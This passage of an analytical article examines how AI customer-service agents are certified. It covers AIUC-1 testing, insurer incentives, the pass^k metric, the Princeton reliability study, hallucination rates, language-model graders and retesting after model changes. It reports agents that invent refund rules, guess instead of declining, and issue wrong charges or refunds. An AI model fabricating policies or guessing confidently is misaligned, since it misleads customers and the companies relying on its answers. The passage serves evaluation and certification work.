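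An earlier release, copied in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* and *Third-party testing of tool calls*, makes both tests mandatory and requires the test reports to cover the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for fixing problems. But a report could be complete whether the agent invents a refund rule in one conversation out of ten or one out of ten thousand. AIUC reviews the results before it issues a certificate and presumably refuses some applicants, but a buyer cannot learn from the published requirements what result would lead to a refusal.

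Another part of the standard, an optional one on quality management, does mention performance targets, but the vendor sets them. AIUC's advice to banks is better than its standard on this point. In a worked example about unauthorised refunds, AIUC says the report should record the acceptance criteria along with the findings, and leaves the bank to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

### What the certificates cover

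UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, says in *AIUC-1 certification* that it is the first company of its kind to obtain the certificate. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the certificate's scope includes three products, Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot, and that the evaluation uses more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, has also announced a certificate.

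The voice-software company ElevenLabs obtained insurance along with its certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy and that the certification involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations.

A buyer can't tell from these scenario counts how many scenarios an agent failed. The testers model the simulations on known AI failures, so the tests can be very good at finding faults, but they don't provide an estimate of how often faults occur. Even 5,000 simulations without a failure would not give a failure rate for ordinary customers. The rule of three would put that rate below 0.06 per cent only if the simulations were a random sample of real conversations.

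The certificates also cover platforms on which other companies build agents. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, and a dentist's booking agent could have quite different instructions and tools from a bank's sales agent. AIUC itself tells banks that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. A bank should therefore test its own agent, even if the platform's certificate is sound.

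### Does insurance reward honest testing?

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, including Schellman and BSI, which audits operational controls for the scheme. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data.

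AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to test honestly, since AIUC would itself lose money if certified agents failed. This is a serious argument, because TÜV AUSTRIA and the credit rating agencies lack that incentive. A certifier in that position will also collect data on which failures are expensive.

However, an insurer can profit without a low failure rate, as long as it knows the rate and charges enough. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year and causes 500 losses of $200 each. A premium of $150,000 would cover the $100,000 of losses and leave a profit, so the insurer could certify the agent without requiring improvements. AIUC's incentive to test strictly also depends on how much of each loss it bears. ElevenLabs says its certification let "leading insurers" underwrite the cover, and if other companies carry most of the risk, AIUC would lose less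 if its test were too lenient. Many failures also never become claims. For example, a passenger who is wrongly told that a $40 fee is not refundable will probably just pay it.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance and warns that relying on a few providers could create "correlated false confidence". Publishing failure rates for each certified agent would be a better safeguard than the disclosure or the insurance, because buyers could then apply their own thresholds.

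### One success or eight in a row

If an agent's output varies, a certifier has to decide how many times it must succeed at the same task. Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

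An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight, but it succeeds on all eight only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the version that works. Pass^k is the better measure for the airline, because eight tries represent eight passengers with the same request, and each needs the right answer the first time.

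An average success rate does not determine pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. One agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time on every kind of request. Another might always succeed on nine kinds out of ten and always fail on the tenth, say bookings that involve two airlines. Both average 90 per cent, but the second has a higher pass^8, which is also 90 per cent. The airline could also send the tenth kind of request to its staff. Only repeated tries at the same tasks can distinguish the two agents.

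A certifier could turn this into a test with a pass mark. It might draw 300 requests at random from the airline's records, run each one eight times in a copy of the booking system, and pass a request only if all eight runs succeed. The 2,400 runs give only 300 independent results, because runs of the same request share its difficulties. If 285 requests pass, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that the agent would handle at least about 92 per cent of such requests correctly eight times in a row.

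### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much agents vary. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of general research problems that require web browsing and file handling. They also used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

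| Property | What the team did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents often failed tasks they could solve; they chose similar actions each time, but in a different order |
| Robustness | Rephrased the instructions, made tools fail with 20 per cent probability, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many did worse on rephrased instructions |
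| Predictability | Asked each agent afterwards how confident it was | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it separated successes from failures no better than before |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The team set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where the supplier allowed it, but the results still varied. One cause is the rounding that makes two computers get different outputs from the same network. An applicant therefore cannot make an agent repeatable just by changing a setting. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

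The study's main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Part of this may come from how the team measured consistency. For each task, they took the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculated

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 when all runs have the same outcome and 0 when half succeed. An agent that fails all five runs therefore gets a perfect 1. If a better model succeeds in four of the five, its score drops to 0.36, although any customer would prefer it. Rabanser and colleagues chose measures that were independent of accuracy on purpose, to separate the two questions. That is useful for research, but a certifier who set a minimum for consistency alone could reject the better agent. Pass^k avoids this because only successes count.

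Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, the formula should give 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one score and report safety separately, so that a good average doesn't hide rare but serious failures. The safety score can still hide them, because it is 1 minus the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 8 per cent of tasks scores 0.98, the same as one that commits the most serious violations (severity 1) in 2 per cent. The airline would want a separate limit for the most serious violations, such as sending one passenger's passport details to another.

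The study suggests that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before letting an agent work unsupervised. It proposes no numbers, but says the levels should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to an airline's staff, who can correct its drafts, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself. For each set of tasks, the study used a single program to connect the models to their tools, and a different program could change the results. A certifier would therefore have to repeat the measurements on the finished product.

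### Guessing instead of declining

An agent that doesn't know the answer should say so or pass the customer to a person. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often they guess instead. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions. The firm takes the questions a model could not answer correctly and reports the share on which the model guessed. In its results from October and November 2026, leading models guessed on 4 to 59 per cent of those questions.

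This figure, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", is the share of false answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those it declines, not among all the answers it gives. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives false answers to 59 per cent of the other 100, or 59 questions. A second model answers only 400 correctly and gives false answers to 11 per cent of the other 600, or 66 questions. The second model has a much lower "hallucination rate" but gives slightly more false answers.

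A certifier could infer even less about the airline's agent. The agent looks up fares and rules in the airline's own documents, has instructions about when to decline, and may run with different settings from the ones Artificial Analysis tested. The airline's customers also ask different questions. If the agent uses a model with a high published rate, the certifier has a reason to examine guessing more closely, but the rate cannot replace a test of the agent.

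For such a test, the certifier could write 300 questions that passengers might plausibly ask but the airline's documents don't answer, and count how often the agent invents a rule. If it never does, the true rate for questions of that kind is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The certifier would also need questions that the documents do answer, because an agent that always declined to answer would pass the first test.

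### Language models as graders

People can't read thousands of long conversations every quarter, so testers often have a second language model grade them. Rabanser and colleagues graded safety this way and acknowledge that it raises reliability concerns of its own. The grader's errors matter most when violations are rare.

Suppose the airline's agent breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 conversations. The grader catches 9 of these, but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, or about 20. The tester sees 29 violations and reports a rate of 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the true one. An agent that never broke a rule would still get about 20 flags. A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

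true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.029 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1 per cent. But a small error in the grader's estimated false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If that rate were really 2.5 per cent rather than 2 per cent, the same 29 flags would mean a true rate of only about 0.5 per cent. The tester therefore needs people to label a fairly large sample of conversations, including ones that the grader passed, and has to repeat the labelling whenever the grader's model changes.

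A grader may also share the agent's mistakes, especially if both run on the same model. If the model misreads a rule about connecting flights, the agent will apply it wrongly and the grader will approve the result. Testers can often check actions with an ordinary program instead, such as one that confirms the right amount reached the right account. They could keep the grader for judging wording, such as whether a refusal was clear.

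### Public test sets

The test itself may also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they compared the two sets, accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results better. An agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A certificate based on the full set would have understated the agents' abilities, and an applicant could have failed because of errors in the test.

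Removing the faulty tasks leaves a small test. If an agent solves 24 of 26 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 76 to 98 per cent. Running each task five times adds no new tasks.

Agents that can browse the web may also find the answers to published tasks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new versions of each task, with different names, data formats and faults. This would meet part of Nessler and colleagues' objection to fixed test sets, though developers could still train for the template. For the airline, recent conversations that neither the vendor nor the model's supplier has seen would be an even better test.

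### When the supplier changes the model

TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate applies to the exact weights that its auditors tested, but a company that rents a model often can't see the weights and may not control when they change. Fieldguide, which sells AI software for auditors, gives this as the reason for AIUC-1's quarterly tests, since a year-old pass is very little evidence about the system in use today.

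Guessing rates differ widely between leading models, and a model that is better overall may still guess more often. An airline that switched to a more capable model might therefore get an agent that solves more problems but also invents more rules.

Under AIUC-1, the vendor must define which changes need approval, including the choice of model, and test the system itself before deploying them. The standard gives a 10 per cent change in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. For a good agent, this limit is loose. If its success rate falls from 95 to 87 per cent, the change is under 10 per cent, but failures rise from 5 to 13 in every 100 tries, and the chance of eight successes in a row falls from 66 to 33 per cent.

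The next outside test of the new version might be almost three months away. At 10,000 conversations a day, the agent could hold 900,000 before then. In its submission, AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment whenever the model, prompt or tools change, and the same rule would improve AIUC's own certificate. The reassessment would have to be fairly large, because a tester needs about 430 independent tasks before the change and another 430 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95 to 90 per cent. Using the same tasks both times should reduce the number.

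Some of the evidence remains valid when the model changes. Under D003, the airline might use ordinary software to block any refund above $200 and any tool the agent has no reason to use. A tester can check those limits with conventional methods, and they hold whichever model makes the requests, as long as the agent cannot alter them. They would not stop the agent from sending $60 to the wrong passenger, so the airline would still have to repeat the behavioural tests.
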